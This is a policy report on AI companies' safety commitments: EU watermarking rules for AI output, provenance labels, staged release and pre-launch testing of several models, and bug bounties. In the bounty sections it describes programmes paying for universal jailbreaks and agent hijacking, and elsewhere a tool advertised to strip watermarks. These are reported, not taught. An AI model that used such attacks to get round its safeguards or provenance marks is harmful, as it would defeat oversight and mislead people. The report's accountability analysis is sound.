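Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form machines can read and to make it detectable as AI-made. It covers text as well as images, audio and video. The law firm memo Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives three dates:

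- From 2 August 2026 the duty applies to systems that newly come onto the market.
- From 2 December 2026 it also applies to systems that were already there.
- By 2 February 2027 companies must make their watermark detectors work together, so that people needn't try one after another.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the EU's AI Office handles enforcement where one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. The law requires technical solutions to be effective and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026), and companies and regulators may disagree about how far that is.

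A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed it by the end of July 2026. Signatories must normally use two kinds of mark, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text needs only one, because it can't carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no watermark. The Commission's separate guidelines exclude source code from the duty. Signatories must also provide a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge, and regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must always have free and unrestricted access.

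A company that marks text for European users is therefore now obeying a law. Marking the same text for users in Brazil or the United States may still be voluntary, and the two best-documented companies have made different choices.

### Anthropic marks text everywhere, OpenAI mostly in Europe

Anthropic explained its watermark on 14 August 2026. The company uses a version of SynthID-Text in all Claude models released since 2 August, worldwide, and users can't switch it off. Anthropic says the watermark applies worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region, and that it will keep evaluating other approaches. Users outside Europe would therefore be unwise to treat the current coverage as a lasting promise.

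The reaction suggests that OpenAI's concern about losing customers was realistic. Thousands of people joined the online argument, and Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of users cancelling subscriptions. A tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than ten thousand stars on the software site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. Yet Google had watermarked the text of its Gemini apps since 2024. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) notes that many people were upset at Anthropic even though Google already appeared to be doing something similar. Google had compared ratings of marked and unmarked answers in nearly twenty million live responses and found no significant difference. Users seem to have objected to the idea of a watermark more than to anything they could notice in the text.

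OpenAI followed on 5 October. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with "significant limitations". Eligible EU users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex were to get the watermark over the following weeks. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on anywhere, but it is off by default. Rijo quotes the company as "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" and as wanting room to learn from real-world use. ChatGPT was on the market long before August, so the December deadline presumably applied to it. OpenAI announced its plan about two months before that deadline.

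OpenAI calls the system textGrain, and it is related to Aaronson's scheme. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes how the system limits the randomness that the watermark may use up. This limit makes repeated answers less alike but weakens the signal. In OpenAI's own tests on psychology passages, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught roughly 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was "substantially lower" for text that allows less freedom in word choice, such as mathematics. The old tool's 99.9% figure was given without a passage length, so these results don't show that the new tool is worse.

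The companies' own pages, with Rijo's account of the OpenAI rollout, give this picture of what carries a mark in late 2026:

| Content | Mark | Where it applies | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text | textGrain watermark | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU; elsewhere only for business customers who switch it on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |
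| OpenAI images | Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark | Supported images from ChatGPT, Codex and customers' software | Anyone, on OpenAI's website |
| OpenAI audio | SynthID watermark | Supported audio from OpenAI's tools | Anyone, on OpenAI's website |
| Anthropic text | Watermark based on SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models worldwide, including through cloud partners | Eligible organisations and some business customers |
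| Anthropic files | Content Credentials | Supported file types such as PNG and JPEG | Anyone, with a free checker |

A "supported" model may not always carry a reliable watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with a text watermark, including many from before August. For six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. Someone checking OpenAI's claims would also need to know which users are "eligible", but Rijo found that the company's documents don't give the criteria.

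### A watermark that the public can't read

A parent who suspects that a letter from school was written by ChatGPT still can't check. OpenAI decides case by case who gets its text detector, and the tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. In August Anthropic wrote that it would "soon" offer a detection service. That service is now in private preview for organizations such as regulators, newsrooms and universities, and Anthropic says it plans to widen access. The August post didn't say who would be able to use the service, so it would be harsh to say Anthropic has narrowed its promise.

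There are decent arguments for keeping text detectors from the public. OpenAI cites missed watermarks and false alarms, and a cheat could use a public detector to edit an essay until it passes. But the code of practice promises researchers and fact-checkers unrestricted access, and it isn't clear that an application form with case-by-case approval provides it. On the day of the December deadline, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

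Outsiders also can't test most of what the companies say about their watermarks. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* had to rebuild OpenAI's detector from a technical report to study it. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the claims in the August dispute by how they could be settled. Anyone can check Anthropic's claim that its text contains no hidden characters, and that claim held up. Testing whether the watermark lowers the quality of Claude's answers would require matched answers with and without it, which only Anthropic can produce.

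It is even harder to check whether a watermark can identify users. The published SynthID-Text method puts no information about the user into the text, but a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by finding which key matches the text. No outside test could detect this. Anthropic says that its watermark carries no identifying information. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but only an audit of the keys could confirm it, and Nemecek and colleagues point out that no institution yet exists to do one.

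### Pictures and sound: labels from 2024, watermarks from 2026

OpenAI's pledge covered pictures and sound, and the company acted on it in stages. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it began adding Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images in 2024, and later to the output of its newer image generator and its video generator, Sora. It added SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to images from ChatGPT, Codex and customers' software on 19 May 2026, and to supported audio on 31 July. It had already used visible watermarks in Sora and an audio watermark in its Voice Engine.

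Content Credentials are stored alongside the picture in the file, so they can disappear when someone uploads it, converts it to another format, resizes it or takes a screenshot. A SynthID watermark is part of the pixels or the sound, so it is more likely to survive, but it holds much less information. Heavy compression or cropping can still damage it, and OpenAI warns that an audio clip may be too short for the watermark to be detected.

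Between 2024 and 2026, most of OpenAI's images had only the metadata. Its White House pledge asked for "robust provenance, watermarking, or both", which lets a company choose metadata alone, but metadata may not count as robust. OpenAI itself now writes that metadata "is not foolproof" and gives this as its reason for adding the watermark. It is probably fairest to say that OpenAI kept the pledge weakly for two years, then improved on it by adding a sturdier mark nearly three years after making the promise.

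Other signatories took similar steps. In her reply to the Brennan Center, Schrantz wrote that Amazon puts invisible watermarks in images from its Nova Canvas model and videos from Nova Reel, and adds Content Credentials to the images. Google told the centre that it had extended SynthID from images and audio to text and video from Gemini.

Public checking is weakest for video, at least at OpenAI, whose checker currently supports images, audio files and PDFs. Visitors can upload other kinds of file, but the page doesn't list video among those the checker is designed to read.

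### How a label gets lost on the way to the viewer

Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to make a picture of a flooded street and wants to share it in a family chat. The file starts with Content Credentials in its metadata and a watermark in the image. If the sender shares a screenshot because that is quicker than downloading the file, the Content Credentials are lost. If they share the original file, the chat app may still compress it and drop the metadata. The watermark remains, but if the picture reaches a social network, it helps people there only if the network looks for it and decides to show a label.

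A suspicious cousin can still upload the picture to OpenAI's checker, but has to guess that OpenAI made it, because the tool detects only OpenAI's signals. If another company's generator made the picture, the checker will find nothing. OpenAI rightly doesn't treat that result as proof of a real photograph. The EU's February 2027 deadline for detectors to work together should reduce the guesswork, but it won't restore lost metadata.

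OpenAI can do only part of this itself. In 2026 it had its products certified under the C2PA standard, which gives platforms a trusted way to read its labels and pass them on, but the platforms still have to do so. A company can therefore fully keep a promise to mark pictures without most viewers ever seeing a label, unless somebody also promises to show it.

### What the platforms promised for the 2024 elections

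In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Adobe and others signed an accord against the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. According to Google, the accord covers both deceptive election content that people make with the companies' tools and content that spreads on their platforms.

When the Brennan Center reviewed the accord, it asked signatories to go through the numbered commitments and describe what they had done about each. Several replies were thin:

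- ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, answered the same day and pointed to an update on its election preparations from October.
- Google pointed to a progress page on the accord's own website.
- The chip designer Arm sent a general paragraph about its work on the C2PA standard.
- Amazon answered twelve days after the deadline and described its watermarks, without mentioning the accord.

These answers on the accord are evidence that the companies were working on marking tools, but they include almost nothing about results. No company reported how many deceptive items it found or how often a label reached a voter. It is also hard to hold companies to the accord later, because its title limits it to the 2024 elections. A company that dropped a measure the following year could argue that the promise had expired.

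### Two disclosures in 3,379 ads

*Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company Resemble AI searched Meta's public ad archive for 509 companies in September 2026 and scanned 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram ads. It flagged 3,379 of them, or 8.9%, as AI-made or manipulated. Only two of those had any mention of AI in the ad's text. Resemble AI also checked 971 files for provenance metadata and found none.

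Resemble AI sells detection software, and the report's last page advertises it. The scan used the company's own detector, so the 8.9% figure depends on that detector's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all the files, more than 300 of the 3,379 flagged files would be false alarms. But the main scan ignored sound, so it would have missed a real video with a cloned voice. The finding on disclosure is more reliable than the total, because two would still be a tiny number even if a third of the flagged files were genuine.

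It's less clear who failed, because the study counted mentions of AI in the text that advertisers wrote, not labels that Meta adds. New York and the EU now require disclosure in some ads, mostly from whoever makes or runs them, but Resemble AI couldn't establish where most of the ads had appeared. As for the missing metadata, the tool that made a picture may never have attached any, an editing program may have removed it, or Meta may have stripped it on upload. To find out which, a tester would have to post files known to carry Content Credentials, download them again, and check whether the credentials remain and whether the platform showed a label.

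## Staged release and testing before launch

Testing before launch and staged release can catch problems earlier than labels on generated pictures, which help only after a picture has been made. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months. In 2025, according to press reports, it gave testers only days with a far more capable model. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a minimum testing time, so a shorter test doesn't in itself break a pledge. The disputes have mostly been about what words like "deploy" and "frontier" mean.

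### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam and abuse in bulk. It released a much smaller version, called this an experiment, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

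OpenAI didn't announce a series of steps at first. According to MIT Technology Review, it revised its position in May, when it began to speak of a "staged release". The versions differed in their number of parameters, or weights:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

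Anyone checking the original posts will find slightly different sizes for the first three (117, 345 and 762 million), which OpenAI later revised.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that OpenAI wanted time between versions to study risks and benefits, and to apply what it learned from smaller models to decisions about larger ones. It also wanted to give other researchers and the public time to adapt. Meanwhile, four research partners studied the larger versions: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute.

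In November OpenAI summarised the results. Cornell's researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small gain of 0.19 points between the last two as a reason for releasing the full model. The Middlebury researchers found that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, which the company considered too few to rely on the detector alone.

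OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse. It had watched public forums, where talk of misusing GPT-2 had declined by May, but Solaiman and colleagues admit that states and other skilled groups are harder to observe. Even if nobody misused GPT-2, one release can't show whether the model was never very dangerous or the delay helped people prepare.

A staged release is useful only if the results of one stage can change the next. OpenAI published its six-month review on schedule in August, and wrote that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could still change its plan to release the full model. But the review also showed that one company gains little time by holding back a model. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, other developers had released models larger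 than GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model partly to give them a complete example of a staged release.

### Six months, then a week, then days

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and OpenAI released it the following March. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it had spent more than six months making the model safer before release, and that future models might sometimes need longer.

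In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on the testing of GPT-4o, whose launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said that safety staff had felt pressed to hurry the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

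A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took place in a single week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said a week was enough. He said the company's leaders had agreed in April to launch an earlier version, which his team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. The team had also rehearsed the tests and arranged for evaluators in several cities to stand ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI has also written that more than 70 outside experts helped assess the model's risks.

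Both sides agree about the week of testing but dispute whether it was enough. The fallback plan is a fairly good answer to the complaint about the party, because OpenAI had something to launch even if the new version failed. It is a weaker answer to the problem of rushed review. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have little time to do so. OpenAI published its full safety report, the *GPT-4o System Card*, only in August, three months after the launch.

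Held also said that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future, but the pledge did not specify how many days. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers just days to examine its new model o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report, including the sources' explanation that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious, not less. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also repeats the main finding. All three articles rely on the Financial Times, so they don't independently confirm its report.

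The Financial Times also reported two complaints about the tests themselves:

- **The version.** OpenAI sometimes tested a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model that it then developed further. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.
- **The method.** OpenAI had committed to tests in which experts train a model further on specialised data, to see how much a determined attacker could get out of it. According to the report, it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such training and that it follows best practice and documents its methods.

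Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to time saved by automated tests. Automation can speed up existing tests, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought of yet. According to Windows Central, testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work.

Still, "from six months to days" probably exaggerates the change. The six months cover everything OpenAI did to GPT-4 between training and release, including work to make it behave better, while the days cover only the time that particular testers had with o3. It is also hard to say whether OpenAI broke its 2024 promise of more time. If testing took less than a week, the company didn't keep the promise in any ordinary sense, but the people who spoke to the Financial Times may not have seen all the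 testing.

### What "experimental" meant for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's best-known dispute over a launch was about the paperwork. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the usual report on safety tests. The dates below come mostly from TIME:

- **25 March 2025:** Google released the model under the label "experimental" and said it beat rivals on standard tests "by meaningful margins". Within days it opened the model to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions.
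- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an experimental release. She said that Google had already run safety tests.
- **16 April:** Google published a model card with a brief section on safety.
- **28 April:** It added a 17-page document with details of specific tests. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.
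- **29 August:** The activist group PauseAI UK published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

The letter called the delay a "failure to honour" those commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google had already called the charge "inaccurate" in April.

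The Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, requires companies to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it. They must provide "public transparency" about how they do this, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They must also explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, "if at all". The text sets no deadline for publication and doesn't define "deploy".

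The lawmakers have the better argument about the meaning of "deploy". The text makes no exception for experiments, and it is hard to see how opening a model to hundreds of millions of people would not count as deployment. Under Google's reading, a company could postpone its duties for as long as it called a model experimental. Doshi said that an experimental release was meant to let people use a model in a limited way and improve it before the full launch. That would be a staged release, but the limited stage lasted only days.

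The text favours Google on the timing of the report. It sets no deadline, so a delay of three or even five weeks doesn't clearly break the promise. The lawmakers' request for a set timeline also suggests that the text didn't supply one.

Google's position is weakest on outside testers. In April it didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model. Its 28 April document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google later told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after the release. The Seoul text didn't require a government test before launch, because companies need to consider outside results only "as appropriate". But the companies did promise to explain who was involved, and Google explained very little of this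 in its document.

The most important duty is to assess the risks before deployment, and outsiders have only Google's word that it did so. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the late, thin report suggested that Google hadn't finished testing the model before releasing it. He said Google might instead now be holding back results until a model reached all its users. A slow review of the report would also have delayed it. The delay is therefore a reason to ask about the testing, but it doesn't prove that the testing was late.

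Google's White House pledge left less room for interpretation. The July 2023 text listed reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", so it covers a model once the public can use it, whatever the company calls it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) argue in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that a model Google advertised as better than its rivals was almost certainly in scope. The reports were meant to help users understand the known limits of the systems they use, but Gemini's users had no such report for three weeks. The White House text sets no deadline either, but Google in effect narrowed the pledge by reading "release" as "final release".

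That April, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul text gives this some support, because it defines frontier AI as systems that match or exceed the most advanced models, and OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many tests. The White House text refers to the "current" frontier. If that means the frontier as of July 2023, GPT-4.1 is almost certainly in scope, since OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI had found some risks in GPT-4o that were below its danger threshold, and without new results outsiders could not tell whether those risks were still below it in GPT-4.1.

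### The case for early release

Companies have a serious argument for releasing a model before they fully understand it. OpenAI calls the practice *iterative deployment*. In its 2023 post on safety, it argued that no laboratory can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, so it releases systems to "a steadily broadening group of people" and improves them as it learns. Because users reach the model through OpenAI's own servers, the company can watch for misuse and change the safeguards. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said more bluntly in 2023, "You have to get it out and test it with people." NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as an example of testing a product on its users, a practice it criticises.

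A rough calculation shows why the argument has some force. Suppose one in 100,000 conversations with Brightwater's chatbot goes badly wrong in a way no tester has foreseen, and each user has ten conversations before the company can react.

| Users | Conversations | Expected bad conversations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 testers | 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 50,000 early customers | 500,000 | 5 | over 99% |
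| 5 million users | 50 million | 500 | practically 100% |

The testers will probably miss the fault, so Brightwater needs real users to find it, but far fewer than five million. A limited release will almost certainly reveal the fault after a handful of bad conversations, provided that someone is checking for problems.

Iterative deployment can replace a fixed schedule of stages if the company starts with a small group, reviews the results before giving more people access, and is able to withdraw access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited internal use of a model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access and added safeguards before restoring it.

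Staged release is no substitute for testing before launch when the first group is everybody, as it nearly was with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also doesn't work for dangers where a single case would be too many. If one of the five bad conversations helps somebody make a biological weapon, what the company learns from it doesn't make up for the harm. Brightwater may not even notice, because a conversation containing a dangerous answer can look like any other successful one.

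A company also can't take back a model once outsiders have its weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only on its own servers in 2022, but whose weights someone leaked 12 days later. The paper also notes that substantial research on a model's effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A stage that lasts a few days may catch crashes and obvious abuse, but few problems that take longer to find.

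### Restricted access returns in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and web browser. It could also write working attacks that exploited them, sometimes for under $50 per run.

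Staged release had a clearer purpose for Mythos than for GPT-2 in 2019. Delaying GPT-2 gave the public time to become more sceptical of what it read, which is hard to measure. With Mythos, defenders could find and repair specific flaws before attackers had the same tool. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) supports part of the case for caution. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

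On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so this step limited what people could do with the model rather than who could use it. Within days the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

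The most obvious reason staging came back is the danger of the models, but staging had also become cheaper. OpenAI gave GPT-2's weights away, so holding them back brought in no money. A company that sells access through its own servers can charge selected customers during the restricted stage. If Anthropic really was months ahead of its rivals, it also risked losing few customers by waiting from April to June. That would make staging a poor guide to what a company will do when a competitor has an equally good model, the situation OpenAI reportedly faced with o3.

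Other commercial motives are harder to judge. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, lists the withholding of Mythos, the public release and Anthropic's filing to sell shares on the stock market among the events of the same six months. A company about to go public has good reason both to avoid a disaster and to show investors a product that everyone can buy. Telling the world that a model is too dangerous to release is also useful publicity. We can't tell from the order of events how much any of these motives mattered.

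Anthropic took its own two steps before the Commerce Department issued its order, so the order can't explain them unless the company expected it. The order gives other developers a new reason to limit their first releases, because a limited release that officials accept is better for business than a wide one that they shut down. But a company that restricts a release because a government ordered it to isn't keeping a pledge.

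### The launches side by side

The dash marks a date missing from this comparison, not a missing report.

| Model | Time in testing | Stages of access | Date of safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Nine months between the first and last versions | Four sizes, February to November 2019; research partners had larger versions early | August 2019, updated in November |
| GPT-4 | More than six months, including work to make it safer | Paying ChatGPT subscribers first | March 2023, with the release |
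| GPT-4o | One week for the Preparedness Framework tests | Launch in May 2024 with some multimedia features held back | August 2024 |
| o3 | Days, according to the Financial Times | Public release in April 2025 | April 2025, with the release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Before release, according to Google, which gave no length | "Experimental" from 25 March 2025; all free users within days | 16 April 2025, with details on 28 April |
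| Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | About two months between restricted and general access | Selected organisations from April 2026; general use with safeguards from 9 June, then a US suspension order within days | – |

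## Bug bounties: programmes that stay open while covering less

A company learns of a fault through a limited release only if someone who notices it reports it, and a bug bounty gives outsiders a reason to report it. In the fourth White House commitment, companies promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or to "include AI systems in their existing ...".

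Such reports can concern two kinds of flaw. A *security flaw* lets someone steal data or use a system without permission, for example by opening a stranger's chat history. A *model-behaviour flaw* makes a model produce harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon, without anyone breaking into a system. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules.

The White House gives unsafe behaviour as an example of a weakness. But a company can choose the second option and add its chatbot to a bounty that pays only for security flaws. On a literal reading, it then keeps the pledge without paying anyone for reports of unsafe behaviour.

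### From report to payment

The rules that Anthropic published on 7 May 2026 are typical of a security bounty. Suppose a student discovers that they can open another customer's files:

1. The student stops as soon as they can prove that the flaw exists, and keeps none of the files.
2. They send a report through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms. It must include a working proof and steps that Anthropic can repeat.
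3. Anthropic acknowledges the report within three business days and checks whether the flaw is real.
4. If it is, and nobody reported it earlier, the student can get a reward, and Anthropic works on a repair.
5. The student may tell others about the flaw once Anthropic has agreed in writing.

Seven settings decide how much a bounty is worth to the people it is meant to protect:

| Setting | Why it matters | Anthropic's security bounty |
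|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nobody gets paid for a flaw outside it. | Infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks or harmful output |
| Reward | A small one may not repay days of work. | As little as $100, if the report only leads to a clearer warning in the documentation |
| Who may take part | A closed programme misses flaws that strangers find. | Anyone, apart from people under sanctions or in sanctioned countries |
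| Legal protection | Testing a system can look like attacking it. | No legal action over research that Anthropic judges to be in good faith |
| Response time | A flaw stays open while the report waits. | Three business days for an acknowledgement, no deadline for a repair |
| Duration | Flaws also turn up after a programme ends. | No end date |
| Publication | Users learn what was wrong, and other companies can check their own products. | With Anthropic's written agreement |

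A company can tighten any of these while the programme stays open, so it isn't enough to check that a bounty still exists.

### OpenAI's bounties since 2023

OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, three months before it signed the White House list, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes the rules, which put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it also caused a security problem. OpenAI could therefore meet the second option of the commitment on the day it signed, without changing anything.

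OpenAI said it excluded model-safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report them through a form instead, without a reward. Its reasoning has some merit. A company may be able to fix a web page that leaks data in an afternoon, but a model that gives bad medical advice may need more training, and people can disagree about whether the advice was bad.

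Two years later, OpenAI avoided part of the problem. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first *universal jailbreak*, in this case one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of a fixed set of questions about biology and chemistry. This test leaves little to argue about, but it only covers dangers OpenAI has already thought of.

The main changes were these:

| Date | Programme | What it pays for | Who may take part | Top reward |
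|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Security bounty | Security flaws | The public | $20,000 |
| March 2025 | Security bounty | Security flaws | The public | $100,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 biology bounty | A universal jailbreak on ten questions | Accepted applicants | $25,000 |
| March 2026 | Safety bounty | Hijacked AI agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account bans | The public | $7,500 |
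| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 biology bounty | A universal jailbreak on five questions | Accepted applicants | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | Ongoing biology bounty | A universal jailbreak of the newest model | Accepted applicants, who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
| November 2026 | Security bounty | Security flaws | The public | $172,000 with bonuses |

On the whole, OpenAI's programme is widening. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* describes the 2025 rise, and Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that typical rewards for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average in November. OpenAI also paid the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days.

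The second biology bounty is harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered the model in only one product, the desktop version of Codex. Its description no longer mentioned chemistry, or the $10,000 prize for a team that needed several prompts. But five questions are probably easier to get through than ten, so a hunter may have had a better chance of winning the main prize. In July OpenAI (2026) replaced these short campaigns with a programme that has no end date, and doubled the reward.

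The public safety bounty leaves a larger gap. OpenAI (2026) pays for attacks that work at least half the time and take over an *agent*, a program that acts on a user's behalf. Jailbreaks are still out of scope, although the company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix. So someone outside the biology programme who finds a way to get dangerous answers from ChatGPT can't count on being paid. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, gives the top safety reward as $7,500, when the top security reward was $100,000. The difference may be partly because criminals also pay for security flaws.

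The security bounty's results are also easier to find. By March 2026 it had rewarded 409 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine, or about eleven or twelve a month. OpenAI also publishes records of security flaws that outsiders report, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and other model-safety issues. The biology testers sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public depends on OpenAI to learn what they found.

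OpenAI's non-disclosure rule was controversial from the start. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told TechTarget in 2023 that it was "shortsighted". She said that the best researchers won't give up the right to speak for pay that isn't guaranteed, and that the public should know about risks a company chooses not to fix. Her argument seems right for most security flaws, but it's less clear for a prompt that extracts help with a biological weapon, since publishing the prompt could help somebody use it. OpenAI could still publish how many such prompts testers had found and how long the repairs took.

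### Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic also separates security from model behaviour, and pays for jailbreaks through invite-only programmes. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. It raised the maximum to $25,000 for a test that ended on 18 May 2025, and began a successor four days later (Anthropic, 2025), so anyone who checked between the two might have recorded a lapse.

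Anthropic also lists a bug bounty among the measures it takes to meet ASL-3, a level of protection in its safety framework. Ending that bounty without a replacement would weaken the framework too.

In May 2026, Anthropic stopped taking reports through an older disclosure programme, whose rules mentioned no rewards, and sent researchers to its bug bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026). This mostly widened what Anthropic offers, although it looks like a closure. Both programmes' rules exclude jailbreaks and give an email address for reporting them.

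The new rules are slightly weaker in one respect. Under the old rules, Anthropic promised to "collaborate expeditiously" with researchers on the safe and timely disclosure of their findings. The new rules still support publication in principle but omit that promise, so a researcher could wait a long time for written permission.

Google has also widened its coverage of AI. According to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, that year it moved AI reports from its abuse programme to a separate AI bounty and added AI features to its Chrome browser bounty. But jailbreaks, prompt injections (planted text that a model treats as instructions) and alignment issues are out of scope, SecurityWeek reports. Google wants to hear about them but doesn't think a reward programme is "the right format for addressing content-related issues". OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023, but its later biology bounties showed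 that at least some of these issues can fit into a reward programme.

Microsoft's code-hosting site, GitHub, has split its bug bounty programme into a public and a private scheme, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). A private scheme may get trusted researchers a faster answer. It narrows the programme only if newcomers can now report less, or earn less for the same flaw.

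Meta's bug bounties seem to cover more than Google's. The Future of Life Institute counts it as progress that Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risk factors.

### Scores for outside reporting

On outside reporting, the 16 White House signatories averaged 34.4% in the scoring by Wang and colleagues, and eight of them got zero.

That average is 11 points out of a possible 32, because each of the 16 companies could score one point for each of the two options. Eight companies scored at all, so three must have got both points and five must have got one. Since either option was enough, half of the companies had shown that they kept the commitment, even though the average score was about a third.

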